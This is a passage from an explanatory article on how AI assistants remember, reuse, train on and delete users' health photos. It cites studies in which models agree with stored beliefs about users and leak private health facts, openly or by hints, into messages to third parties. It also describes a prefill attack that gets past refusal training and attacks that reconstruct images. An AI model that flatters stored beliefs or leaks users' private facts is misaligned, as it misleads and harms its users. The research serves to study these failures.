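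The researchers compared otherwise identical versions of the system with and without a stage that holds pictures as pending. The stage raised accuracy on questions about recurring people from 60% to 95%, but accuracy on facts visible only in a picture was slightly lower with it (76.1%) than without it (79.6%). The results therefore give little reason to think that waiting would stop the system from assigning a partner's medicine to the user.

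VisualMem is a research system, and OpenAI's memory page does not describe how ChatGPT turns pictures into memories. The test also gives a system points for recalling a private fact but no credit for deciding not to keep one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that better visual memory could be used for profiling and surveillance, and they call for user control and careful limits on sensitive inferences.

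### When memories return in answers to the user

Remembered health information can be useful. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads work on personalisation at OpenAI, told Axios that she asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a favourable story from someone who works on the product, but an assistant without memory can't give this kind of help.

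The same persistence can be tiresome. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told his chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then attributed his busy schedule and a bad day at work to the divorce, according to *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in *Hindustan Times*. After he mentioned trying to lose weight, the chatbot brought that up when he was looking for a restaurant on holiday.

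Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for this kind of behaviour. Each of their 500 cases combines a question with four to 16 invented memories. In 200 cases, the question is about one part of life, such as work, and an irrelevant memory comes from another, such as health. The model fails if that memory inappropriately shapes its answer. Another 200 cases test whether a stored belief or trait makes the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The remaining 100 test whether the model uses a memory when it should.

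The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and 97% for undue agreement. In both groups, the researchers counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. They consider the agreement cases close to real use, so they treat the 97% as an approximation of the risk in deployed assistants. They chose the irrelevant-memory cases partly for their difficulty, so the 53% also reflects how hard the test is. Models differed widely on those cases. GPT-5.2 let irrelevant memories into its answers in only 4% of the cases, but it also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23%. The figures were 18% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.5, which, like GPT-5.2, now has a successor.

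Undue agreement could be the more serious problem for someone with a rash. Suppose the saved note reads "has contact dermatitis", and six months later the user uploads a photo of ringworm, a fungal infection. A model that defers to the note may repeat the old diagnosis. *PersistBench* had only 17 health cases of this type, but models failed 89% of them on average.

### When memories return in messages to other people

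Assistants also write to other people on their users' behalf, and a memory that would only be irritating in an answer can do harm in an email. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested this risk. Its name refers to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting.

One study used ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts covering health, money, relationships and other areas. A model received all of a person's facts as memories and had to write messages for about 45 purposes, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical examination. The same fact can be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. For example, high blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to an investment adviser.

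GPT-5 judged which facts were appropriate by answering as three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. The researchers kept only the judgements that all three agreed on. Another model then checked which facts appeared in each message.

The main measure is a worst-case one, which counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once, in any message where it doesn't belong, across five attempts at each message. Leakage ranged from 14.8% of facts for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed.

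More facts leaked as the assistant did more tasks. With GPT-5, 0.1% of the facts had leaked after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the total reached 25.1%. Repetition explains part of this increase. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact each time it writes a message, the chance of revealing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, five attempts give a 23% chance.

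The leaked health details were often precise. In a message asking a financial aid office to consider changed circumstances, a model included the date a doctor had increased the dose of a blood pressure medicine. A loan application included the applicant's drop in weight from 102 kg to 85 kg. The models often identified the right general subject for a message but couldn't tell which details within it were necessary.

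The profiles were artificial and the models are no longer current. A careful user would also read a draft and delete the line about blood pressure before sending it, but has no chance to do so when an assistant sends messages itself.

Newer models name sensitive facts less often when told to be careful, but they still reveal them through hints. Huang and colleagues studied this in October 2026. Suppose the user has diabetes and the assistant is arranging a hotel with a work contact. The assistant doesn't mention diabetes, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the contact can guess that the user has it.

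The researchers combined ten fictional people with ten sensitive attributes. Six of the attributes were health conditions, and the others concerned religion or money. Five models then answered routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. A separate model played the recipient, who saw only the reply and had three guesses at what was private about the sender. To measure how much the sensitive memories added, the researchers subtracted its rate of correct guesses when the memories contained nothing sensitive from its rate when they did. They included only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive information, and again counted a leak if it occurred in any of five replies.

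| Model | Attribute named, ordinary instructions | Attribute guessed, ordinary instructions | Attribute named, told not to overshare | Attribute guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
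| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

An instruction not to overshare almost eliminated explicit disclosure in three of the models, but the recipient could still often work out the attribute. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason made it name attributes less often, but had much less effect on its hints.

In one experiment, researchers removed the name of the condition from GPT-6.1 Sol's memories but kept details such as the supplies that a person with diabetes buys. When the model was told not to overshare, the recipient's first guess at the condition was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the memories could include the name. An assistant that records the sertraline box as "takes sertraline" rather than "has depression" may therefore protect the user very little. Short statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" revealed the condition less often,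 at 14.0%, perhaps because they gave the model fewer details to act on.

### Attempts to keep memories in their place

The simplest remedy is a stricter instruction. In *CIMemories*, this made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate facts but also omit more of the facts needed for the message. Filtering memories has a similar drawback. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed only closely matching memories to the model, they could eliminate the inappropriate use of irrelevant ones, but the model then failed in 97% of the cases where a memory should have helped.

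Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the memories and sorted them under headings such as "Health", "Finance" and "Family". Across seven models, this reduced inappropriate use of irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from roughly 56%. The models also became slightly better at using helpful memories. Sorting takes few resources and no retraining, but most failures remained, and the models' tendency to agree with stored beliefs barely changed.

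Retraining the model has produced a much larger improvement on one test. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes SELFCI, a method in which a model first explains why each fact should or should not appear in a message. Two copies of the model then serve as teachers, one given the explanations for including facts and the other given those for leaving facts out. The model learns to favour wording that both teachers would accept.

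After 48 tasks on *CIMemories*, a small open model trained with SELFCI had leaked fewer than 5% of the facts, compared with about 26% without that training. On SELFCI's own test, the trained model included everything necessary and nothing inappropriate in only 55% of cases, up from 36%. *CIMemories* counts a fact as leaked only if the message states it in full, so even with a low score, a recipient could still guess the fact from hints. Testing SELFCI on *InferPriv* would be an obvious next step.

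All these methods start from a memory that already exists. Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers that the most effective protection is to keep problematic memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately.

### Wrong and outdated memories

A memory can also be about the wrong person. Hindustan Times gives the example of a parent who asks about symptoms of ADHD, an attention disorder, in a child. Weeks later the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors its suggestions as if the parent had attention problems. The article offers this as an illustration and doesn't document a particular case, but the mistake is plausible. A close-up photo of a child's forearm doesn't show whose arm it is, and a parent in a hurry may just ask "what's this rash?"

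Google has described a similar error involving photos. In its hypothetical example, Gemini finds hundreds of pictures of a user at a golf course and infers that he loves golf, when he was there for his son. Shared accounts cause the same confusion, because one partner's medical question can influence the answers the other receives.

Some errors come from reading too much into a request. Dash and colleagues found that when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant saved the memory "User likes Nirvana". That guess is harmless and probably right. Inferring "has gout" from "what can people with gout eat?" would be harmful and unreliable, since the user may be cooking for a guest.

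Other memories were once true but are now out of date. A rash clears up, but "has contact dermatitis" remains in memory. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories, and the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. Users can see a mistake like that in a picture, but advice that assumes an old illness, or a medicine they stopped taking last year, may look reasonable.

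Users can correct these mistakes if they notice them. ChatGPT lets them edit the summary, and Google says it has added a way to block particular information from coming up again. When an assistant misreads a photo, the user sees the wrong answer straight away and can question it. The mistake is harder to notice once it is in memory, because it can affect answers on other subjects, where the user has no reason to look for it.

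## Are the photos and answers reused for training, human review or advertising?

Training, human review and advertising help the company improve its model, check its answers or earn money, while memory helps the same user in later chats. On an ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI account, the company may use a chat about a rash, usually including the photo, for at least one of these three purposes unless the user changes a setting.

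### What the companies allow

On Free, Plus and Pro accounts, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on until the user switches it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. While it is on, OpenAI may train on prompts, answers, images and files. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations in the separate health feature, according to its *Health Privacy Notice*.

Google's equivalent setting is "Keep Activity". The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that while it is on, Google may use chats and uploaded photos to train its models, with help from human reviewers. The *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says Google does not use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that service, but a photo falls under Gemini's rules once the user shares it with Gemini. By default, Google does not train on video from Gemini Live, which lets people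 talk to the assistant while pointing a camera at something, although it may still use the transcript.

Anthropic used to train on Claude conversations only if users opted in. In August 2025 it announced a switch to an opt-out model, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Existing users had to choose whether to allow training to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025.

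According to Meta's help page *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, Meta uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve those AIs. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Facebook's policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. In 2025, at least some users could object through a form, and Meta promised not to use objectors' AI interactions in future development of its generative models.

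The dates in this table show when each rule was current.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) | Meta AI (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro (November 2026) | Yes, while Keep Activity is on (May 2026) | Yes, unless the user switches it off; existing users had to choose (August 2025) | Yes (undated help page) |
| Uploaded images | Included (October 2026) | Included (May 2026) | Included, as content of the conversation (December 2025) | Included, as content shared with the AI (December 2025) |
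| How to opt out | "Improve the model for everyone" (November 2026) | Keep Activity (May 2026) | Model improvement setting (July 2026) | Objection form (2025) |
| Effect on earlier chats | None: covers new conversations only (August 2026) | None: covers future chats only (May 2026) | Keeps them out of future training, but not out of finished models or runs in progress (July 2026) | Covers future development only (2025) |
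| Human review | To improve models, unless the user opts out; also for abuse, support and legal matters (October 2026) | A subset of chats; for safety even with Keep Activity off (May 2026) | To improve models, only with the setting on (September 2026) | Yes, under terms that allow "automated or manual" review (March 2026) |
| Advertising | Chats help select ads on Free and Go; no ads near personal health chats (October 2026) | Chats not used for ads (May 2026) | No ads planned (2026) | Chats help select ads; health topics excluded (October 2025) |

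According to the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the training setting is on by default in every consumer chatbot the writer could think of.

The row on earlier chats probably matters most to someone who learns about the setting after sending a photo. In ChatGPT and Gemini, turning the setting off then doesn't affect that photo, so the user also has to delete the chat. Anthropic's setting is more useful here because turning it off also excludes old conversations from future training, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

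### Exceptions to the opt-out

The feedback button is the easiest exception to the opt-out to trigger. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, if the user presses thumbs up because the assistant's suggestion about the soap was right, OpenAI may train on the photo, the medicine box and everything else they typed, as well as the answer they rated.

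When a user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google can use the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads, and keep the reviewed material for up to three years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after separating it from the user's ID.

Safety checks are another exception. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user's training setting. A photo of a naked or injured body seems more likely than most uploads to set off an automatic check, so this exception may affect the users who most want to keep their photos out of training. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, which has little to do with medical photos. Google says its activity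 settings do not control the use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

### Using the conversation to choose ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and may show them to adults on its Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The system chooses ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and memories. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI does not place ads near personal health conversations, so the chat about the forearm should not show an ad for skin cream.

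That rule governs where ads appear, but it does not clearly stop a health memory from influencing an ad next to a later chat about something else. For example, if the user asked about washing machines the following week, an ad for sensitive-skin detergent would not obviously break the rule. Users can prevent this by switching off the use of past chats and memory for ads.

Meta made a broader change on 16 December 2025, when it began using conversations with its AI to choose ads and other content. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta excludes health, sexual orientation and several other subjects from ad selection. It does not say that the exclusion also covers posts and reels, so a conversation about a skin condition might affect those. MacRumors (2025) reported that users can adjust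 their ad preferences but cannot opt out of this use of their chats.

Google does not use Gemini chats for ads and promises to tell users if that changes. Anthropic has said publicly that it does not plan to put ads in Claude, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

### From a chat to a training example

Companies publish little about how they turn conversations into training examples. The fullest account comes from leaked documents about Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed the programme. The reports on Lily and the companies' help pages suggest that the process has four steps.

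1. **Selection.** The company leaves out users who have opted out, apart from the exceptions above, and takes a sample of the remaining conversations. Google describes its sample only as a subset.
2. **Removal of personal details.** OpenAI runs conversations through a program called Privacy Filter, which looks for names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them.
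3. **Labelling.** A Lily contractor summarises what the user wanted, then criticises several versions of the answer and rates them from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. At Google, reviewers also suggest better answers.
4. **Training.** The developer uses the ratings or improved answers to adjust the model. In the simplest method, the model receives the question and photo and predicts the preferred answer piece by piece, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly so that this answer becomes more likely.

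Lily's reviewers check whether the reply answers the question and look for flattery, excess emojis and stock AI phrases. Tom's Hardware reported that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, though another team may do so. A reviewer could therefore give high marks to a tactful answer about contact dermatitis when the rash is ringworm. Users who ask medical questions may give up some privacy without the review improving the diagnoses.

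With each conversation, the reviewer also receives a "user memories summary", an overview of the user's earlier dealings with ChatGPT that can include personal context and sometimes a location. If the summary mentions dermatitis, a contractor could learn about it while rating an answer about birthday cakes. This makes a memory the user didn't ask ChatGPT to save more serious than it looks in the settings.

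### What contractors have seen

Lily's contractors do not see usernames, but the conversations sometimes include sensitive personal information. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter can miss unusual identifying details and "content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. In some chats, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

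OpenAI discloses on its consumer data page that authorised staff and service providers may read content to improve models, and it advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. But the page refers to a "limited number" of people, which is a favourable way to describe a programme that employs hundreds of contractors. The advice also fits poorly with how people use the product, since millions ask it health questions.

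Anthropic also uses human reviewers. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Anthropic told 404 Media that reviewers see conversations only from users who have the model improvement setting on, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

The best-documented cases involving images come from Meta. In August 2025, four contract workers told Business Insider about reviewing conversations with Meta's AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that users had sent selfies and "explicit photos". Two of the four workers had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. The contractors also saw names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for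 other companies.

Four people cannot establish how often this happens, but Meta's reply largely supports them. Meta said that it limits what contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may access certain personal information under its published policies. *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, classified the case as harm that had already occurred.

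More intimate material reached reviewers through Meta's camera glasses. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya who labeled footage for AI training had watched people undressing and using the toilet. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*. The workers also saw credit card numbers. Meta said it filters the data first to protect people's privacy.

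Two plaintiffs filed a class action on 4 March. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama, the workers' employer, and that Sama gave 1,108 people six days' notice. It also reports that regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations.

Some of the people in that footage did not know the glasses were recording, whereas someone who uploads a photo of a rash has chosen to take and send it. The case still shows how much a company's filter can let through. If a filter fails to stop footage of someone undressing, there is little reason to expect it to stop a photo of a rash on someone's thigh.

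### Why removing the name is not enough

A program can find an email address in a chat by its recognisable form, but the identifying details in a photo of a body have no such standard form. A partner or colleague can recognise someone by a surgical scar or a pattern of moles, and a stranger could match either to a holiday picture on social media. In the forearm photo, the medicine box may have a pharmacy label with the patient's name. Even without a label, a friend could identify the patient from the kitchen tiles.

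The text accompanying a photo makes the user easier to identify. A typed history might mention the user's age and work as a florist, because both help explain a rash, and the memory summary might add a city. Each detail is harmless by itself, but few florists of that age in that city will have the same scar.

Cropping the picture to the rash would remove the box and the kitchen, but the scar may be next to the rash, and the assistant may need to see the surrounding skin to give a good answer.

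### Can a model remember one photo?

A trained model can memorise a single training example well enough for someone to reproduce it or detect that it was in the training data, even though the model doesn't store photos as files.

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how such traces form. They invented 100 people and generated pictures and written descriptions of each. They then trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name the person in a picture, and tested it on an unseen picture of the same person.

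When the researchers trained the model on one picture of each person, repeated up to 100 times, recognition improved at first but got worse after about 25 repetitions because the model was learning the picture instead of the person. When they used a different picture each time, it reached high accuracy without this decline. Larger versions of Gemma learned better still. A model trained on pictures could also name people from written descriptions, though less accurately.

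Repetition and variety therefore both matter. Someone who photographs a rash every week for a year gives a model much more to learn from than someone who does it once. The experiment made learning easy because every picture came with a name and the training covered only 100 people. A company training an assistant removes many of the names and mixes each photo with an enormous amount of other material.

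Three things could still go wrong, and assessing each one takes different evidence. None of the experiments below followed a photo that appeared only once in a commercial assistant's training data, so the likelihoods are judgements.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), Nguyen, Ho and colleagues tried to reconstruct private training images. Their attack repeatedly alters an artificial image until the model responds to it as it would to the original. The attack succeeded 61.21% of the time in their human evaluation, though a success is a recognisable likeness and not necessarily a copy of the original picture. The method also needs mathematical information from inside the model, which outsiders cannot get from ChatGPT or Gemini.

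A model that answers only in text is very unlikely to reproduce a photo it has seen once. The risk would be greater if the company used the same photo to train an image generator, because earlier researchers got such systems to produce exact replicas of training pictures, as Wen and colleagues note.

Revealing that an image was in a model's training set can itself expose sensitive information, for instance if the model was trained only on images of patients at an HIV clinic. Early tests seemed to detect membership well, but *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) found that the images inside and outside the training sets in those tests looked so different that a program could separate them without using the model. The program scored 0.949 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

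*OpenLVLM-MIA* instead uses 6,000 images, with the two groups matched and the training data fully known. On this fairer test, every existing method performed at roughly the level of guessing. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the outside images, no method caught more than 7.8% of the training images, while guessing would catch 5%. Someone trying to prove that a photo of a particular forearm was in the training data would almost certainly fail at present. Better methods may come, and the test does not rule out detecting a picture that a developer used many times.

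Linking a condition to a person would do the most harm, because the model would supply a private fact about someone identifiable. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related attack. The researchers trained models on pictures together with names and personal facts. Given a new picture of the same person, the models could name that person, a partner or the owner of an object. The dataset has seven types of scene, such as couples, colleagues and people with their belongings. Each type includes ten people, with about 25 images per person, divided between training and testing.

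A medical condition could presumably serve as the personal fact. But the attacker in this study collects many pictures, writes the name beside each one and deliberately trains the model on them. The model is unlikely to learn the link from a single forearm photo, because the photo shows no face and the company tries to remove the name. The model could more plausibly learn it if a user sends many photos that show their face and signs their messages, and the filter misses the name.

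For a photo sent once, the dataset is a greater risk than the model trained on it, because the dataset contains the photo itself and a reviewer can look at it without a mathematical attack. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years.

### The OkCupid photos

Personal photos have gone into a training set without their owners' knowledge. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the image-recognition company Clarifai, asked a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid for access to its data. Zeiler wrote that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents cited in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

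OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information. According to the complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises, OkCupid put no restrictions on how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid's policy ruled out such sharing unless the company told users and let them opt out, and it did neither. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its owner, Match, took steps to conceal the sharing.

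The *New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019, which prompted the FTC's investigation. On 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement that bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The companies paid no fine because the FTC cannot impose one for this type of violation. The agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and on 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. This was about 12 years after the transfer. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. It told Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive in some form elsewhere, for example through licensing.

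The photos came from a dating site, not a chatbot, and the users had not asked for any inference. The case still resembles the forearm example because people gave pictures to one service for one purpose, and the company later exposed them to another. A privacy policy prohibited the transfer but did not prevent it.

### Deleting a model and making it forget

Clarifai chose the most thorough remedy, deletion. Once every copy of a model is deleted, nothing it learned can leak from it. But the company also loses everything else the model could do, and no provider is likely to delete its main assistant because one user regrets sending a photo. Training a new model from scratch without the photo would also work, but it would be very expensive.

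*Machine unlearning* tries to avoid this cost by changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning, describes the aim for vision-language models as removing private knowledge that connects images and text while preserving the model's ability to understand images and its general usefulness. One method runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answer less likely. Others alter selected parameters or disable the parts of the network most associated with the private fact.

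Removal tends to damage abilities the developer wants to keep. Wen and colleagues found that the reverse-training method was hard to adjust and badly harmed the model's performance. They instead taught the model wrong names for the people it recognised, but a fact learned in one form, such as pictures, was hard to remove in the other, such as text. A provider might therefore stop an assistant from recognising someone in a photo, while the assistant could still name them from a written description.

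*Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) also addresses the loss of general image understanding. It proposes a method that limits the changes and a test that measures both forgetting and image understanding. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies that test to two recent open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The researchers made the models memorise invented private facts, then compared their method with five others. They scored the quality of the answers separately because a simple test would count gibberish as successful forgetting, since it doesn't reveal the private facts.

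Published results may overstate how well unlearning works. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests often failed to check whether a model had forgotten a person or only its answers about the examples used for unlearning. Those tests also relied on invented facts added shortly beforehand rather than knowledge from the model's original training. When the researchers retested representative methods on real-world knowledge and with new examples, they found substantial gaps between forgetting the examples and forgetting the subject, which casts doubt on conclusions from the older tests.

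Training a model to withhold information is easier than removing the information from it, and the two can look alike. *Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) examined models that developers had trained not to disclose private information in images. The models refused direct requests but could still reveal the information when the researchers supplied the beginning of an answer for them to complete. The researchers call this "illusory protection". The experiment tested images given to the model, not information learned in training, but it shows why a refusal is poor evidence that information has been removed.

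Unlearning is also hard to verify for someone who sent one photo. If no test can reliably show whether the forearm photo was in the training data, no one can reliably confirm that its influence has been removed from the model. This is mildly reassuring, because a trace that the best current methods cannot find is also difficult for a stranger to exploit. The user gains more from keeping the photo out of training, by changing the training setting before sending it and not pressing the thumbs-up button.

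## Can the user have it deleted?

A user can delete most of the copies an assistant keeps of a photo and the assistant's answer, but one deletion rarely removes them all. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete the transcript, the photo and the memory separately, and OpenAI may keep some data afterwards. Even after every record of a fact is gone, a model can sometimes infer it again from the user's other photos.

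### The forearm photo, day by day

Suppose the user sent the forearm photo on 2 November 2026 and deleted the chat three days later. ChatGPT had saved the photo to Library and written the memory "has contact dermatitis". The table applies OpenAI's rules for personal accounts, published in October and November 2026.

| Date | What the user does | What goes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November (day 0) | Sends the photo and reads the answer | Nothing | Transcript, Library photo, saved memory |
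| 5 November (day 3) | Deletes the chat | The transcript, from the user's view | OpenAI's copy of the transcript, Library photo, saved memory |
| 9 November (day 7) | Finds the photo in Library and deletes it | The photo, from the main view | OpenAI's copy of the transcript, photo in Trash, saved memory |
| 12 November (day 10) | Deletes the saved memory | The memory, from future personalisation | OpenAI's copy of the transcript, photo in Trash, possibly a log of the deleted memory |
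| 5 December (day 33) | Nothing | OpenAI's copy of the transcript | Photo in Trash, log of the memory |
| 9 December (day 37) | Nothing | The photo | Log of the memory |
| 12 December (day 40) | Nothing | The log of the memory | Anything covered by OpenAI's exceptions |

The December dates are deadlines, because OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the chat in the meantime. If the user had stopped on day 3, thinking they were done, the photo and the memory would have stayed in the account.

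OpenAI may keep data past the 30-day limit for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account. The user can't tell whether OpenAI did this in the three days before they deleted the chat. Deleting the chat also doesn't change a model that OpenAI has already trained on it.

### Every step of a full deletion

To remove everything within reach, the user has to do the following:

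1. **Delete the chats.** This means the original chat and any other that mentions the rash, including archived ones. Archiving a chat does not shorten the time OpenAI keeps it.
2. **Delete the photo.** It is in Library or, on eligible Plus and Pro accounts, in a newer area called Space. A deleted file can stay in Trash for up to 30 days, but where Trash is available the user can choose "Delete forever" at once.
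3. **Delete the saved memory.** OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.
4. **Clear the memory summary.** The user can delete the item about the rash, or choose "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes everything the summary shows.
5. **Check projects and custom GPTs.** A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with their own instructions and files. Deleting a photo from Library also removes it from projects that use it, but a file uploaded to a custom GPT stays until the user deletes that GPT.
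6. **Check connected apps.** If the user also emailed the photo to a doctor, ChatGPT may be able to read it in Gmail. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but does not delete past chats that used the email.

The user needs to delete the chats as well as the memory, because ChatGPT can create new memories from old chats. OpenAI warns that this may happen when someone turns memory off and later turns it back on. None of these steps deletes copies that other people have saved from a shared link.

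The rules have also changed quickly. TechRadar's *I couldn't figure out how to delete old ChatGPT images* reports that pictures ChatGPT generated before Library arrived in May 2026 had no delete button. The only way to remove one was to find the chat in which ChatGPT had made it and delete the whole conversation. For an uploaded photo in Library, deleting the chat isn't enough.

In October 2026, OpenAI stated on its Library page that files uploaded to ChatGPT's separate health feature were not saved to the user's account. The November version of the page no longer includes that sentence. The practice may not have changed, but users can check Library to see whether their files are there.

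### "Don't mention this again" and temporary chats

The "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT's memory summary reduces future references to a subject but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. If a user chooses it for the rash, ChatGPT will probably mention dermatitis less, but anyone who opens the account can still find the photo and the diagnosis. The user may reasonably conclude, from hearing less about it, that ChatGPT has forgotten it.

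The option suits someone who is tired of hearing about an old illness but wants to keep the record, not someone who regrets sending the photo.

A temporary chat avoids most of the clean-up because it leaves nothing in the chat history, memory or Library. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user had asked about the rash in a temporary chat on 2 November, OpenAI would normally have deleted that copy by 2 December without the user doing anything.

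If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one. ChatGPT may then add the photo to Library and use the conversation for memory. The user also has to choose a temporary chat before sending the photo, when they haven't yet seen the answer.

Meta AI also splits deletion into parts, and a user who forgets the separate command for public posts may leave a conversation open to strangers. That is worse than missing the copy that ChatGPT users are likely to overlook, which is private.

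### When a court overrides deletion

In 2025 a lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other publishers later brought their own cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work, and they objected to OpenAI deleting the logs.

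In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's later replies did not say whether it would. In an *Order* dated 13 May, Judge Wang (2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

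According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with most businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI rule out retention. Someone who asked about a rash through an employer's Enterprise account therefore had more protection than someone using a personal account.

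OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It said it stored the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, most of them news sites.

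The forearm user deleted their chat in November 2026, so the order would affect them only if their account belonged to one of those websites. An American who deleted the same chat in June 2025 would have expected OpenAI to delete its copy by July. Instead, OpenAI had to keep it, and the October 2025 agreement gives no date for its deletion. Neither court document mentions uploaded photos, but a log of ChatGPT's output would include the words "contact dermatitis".

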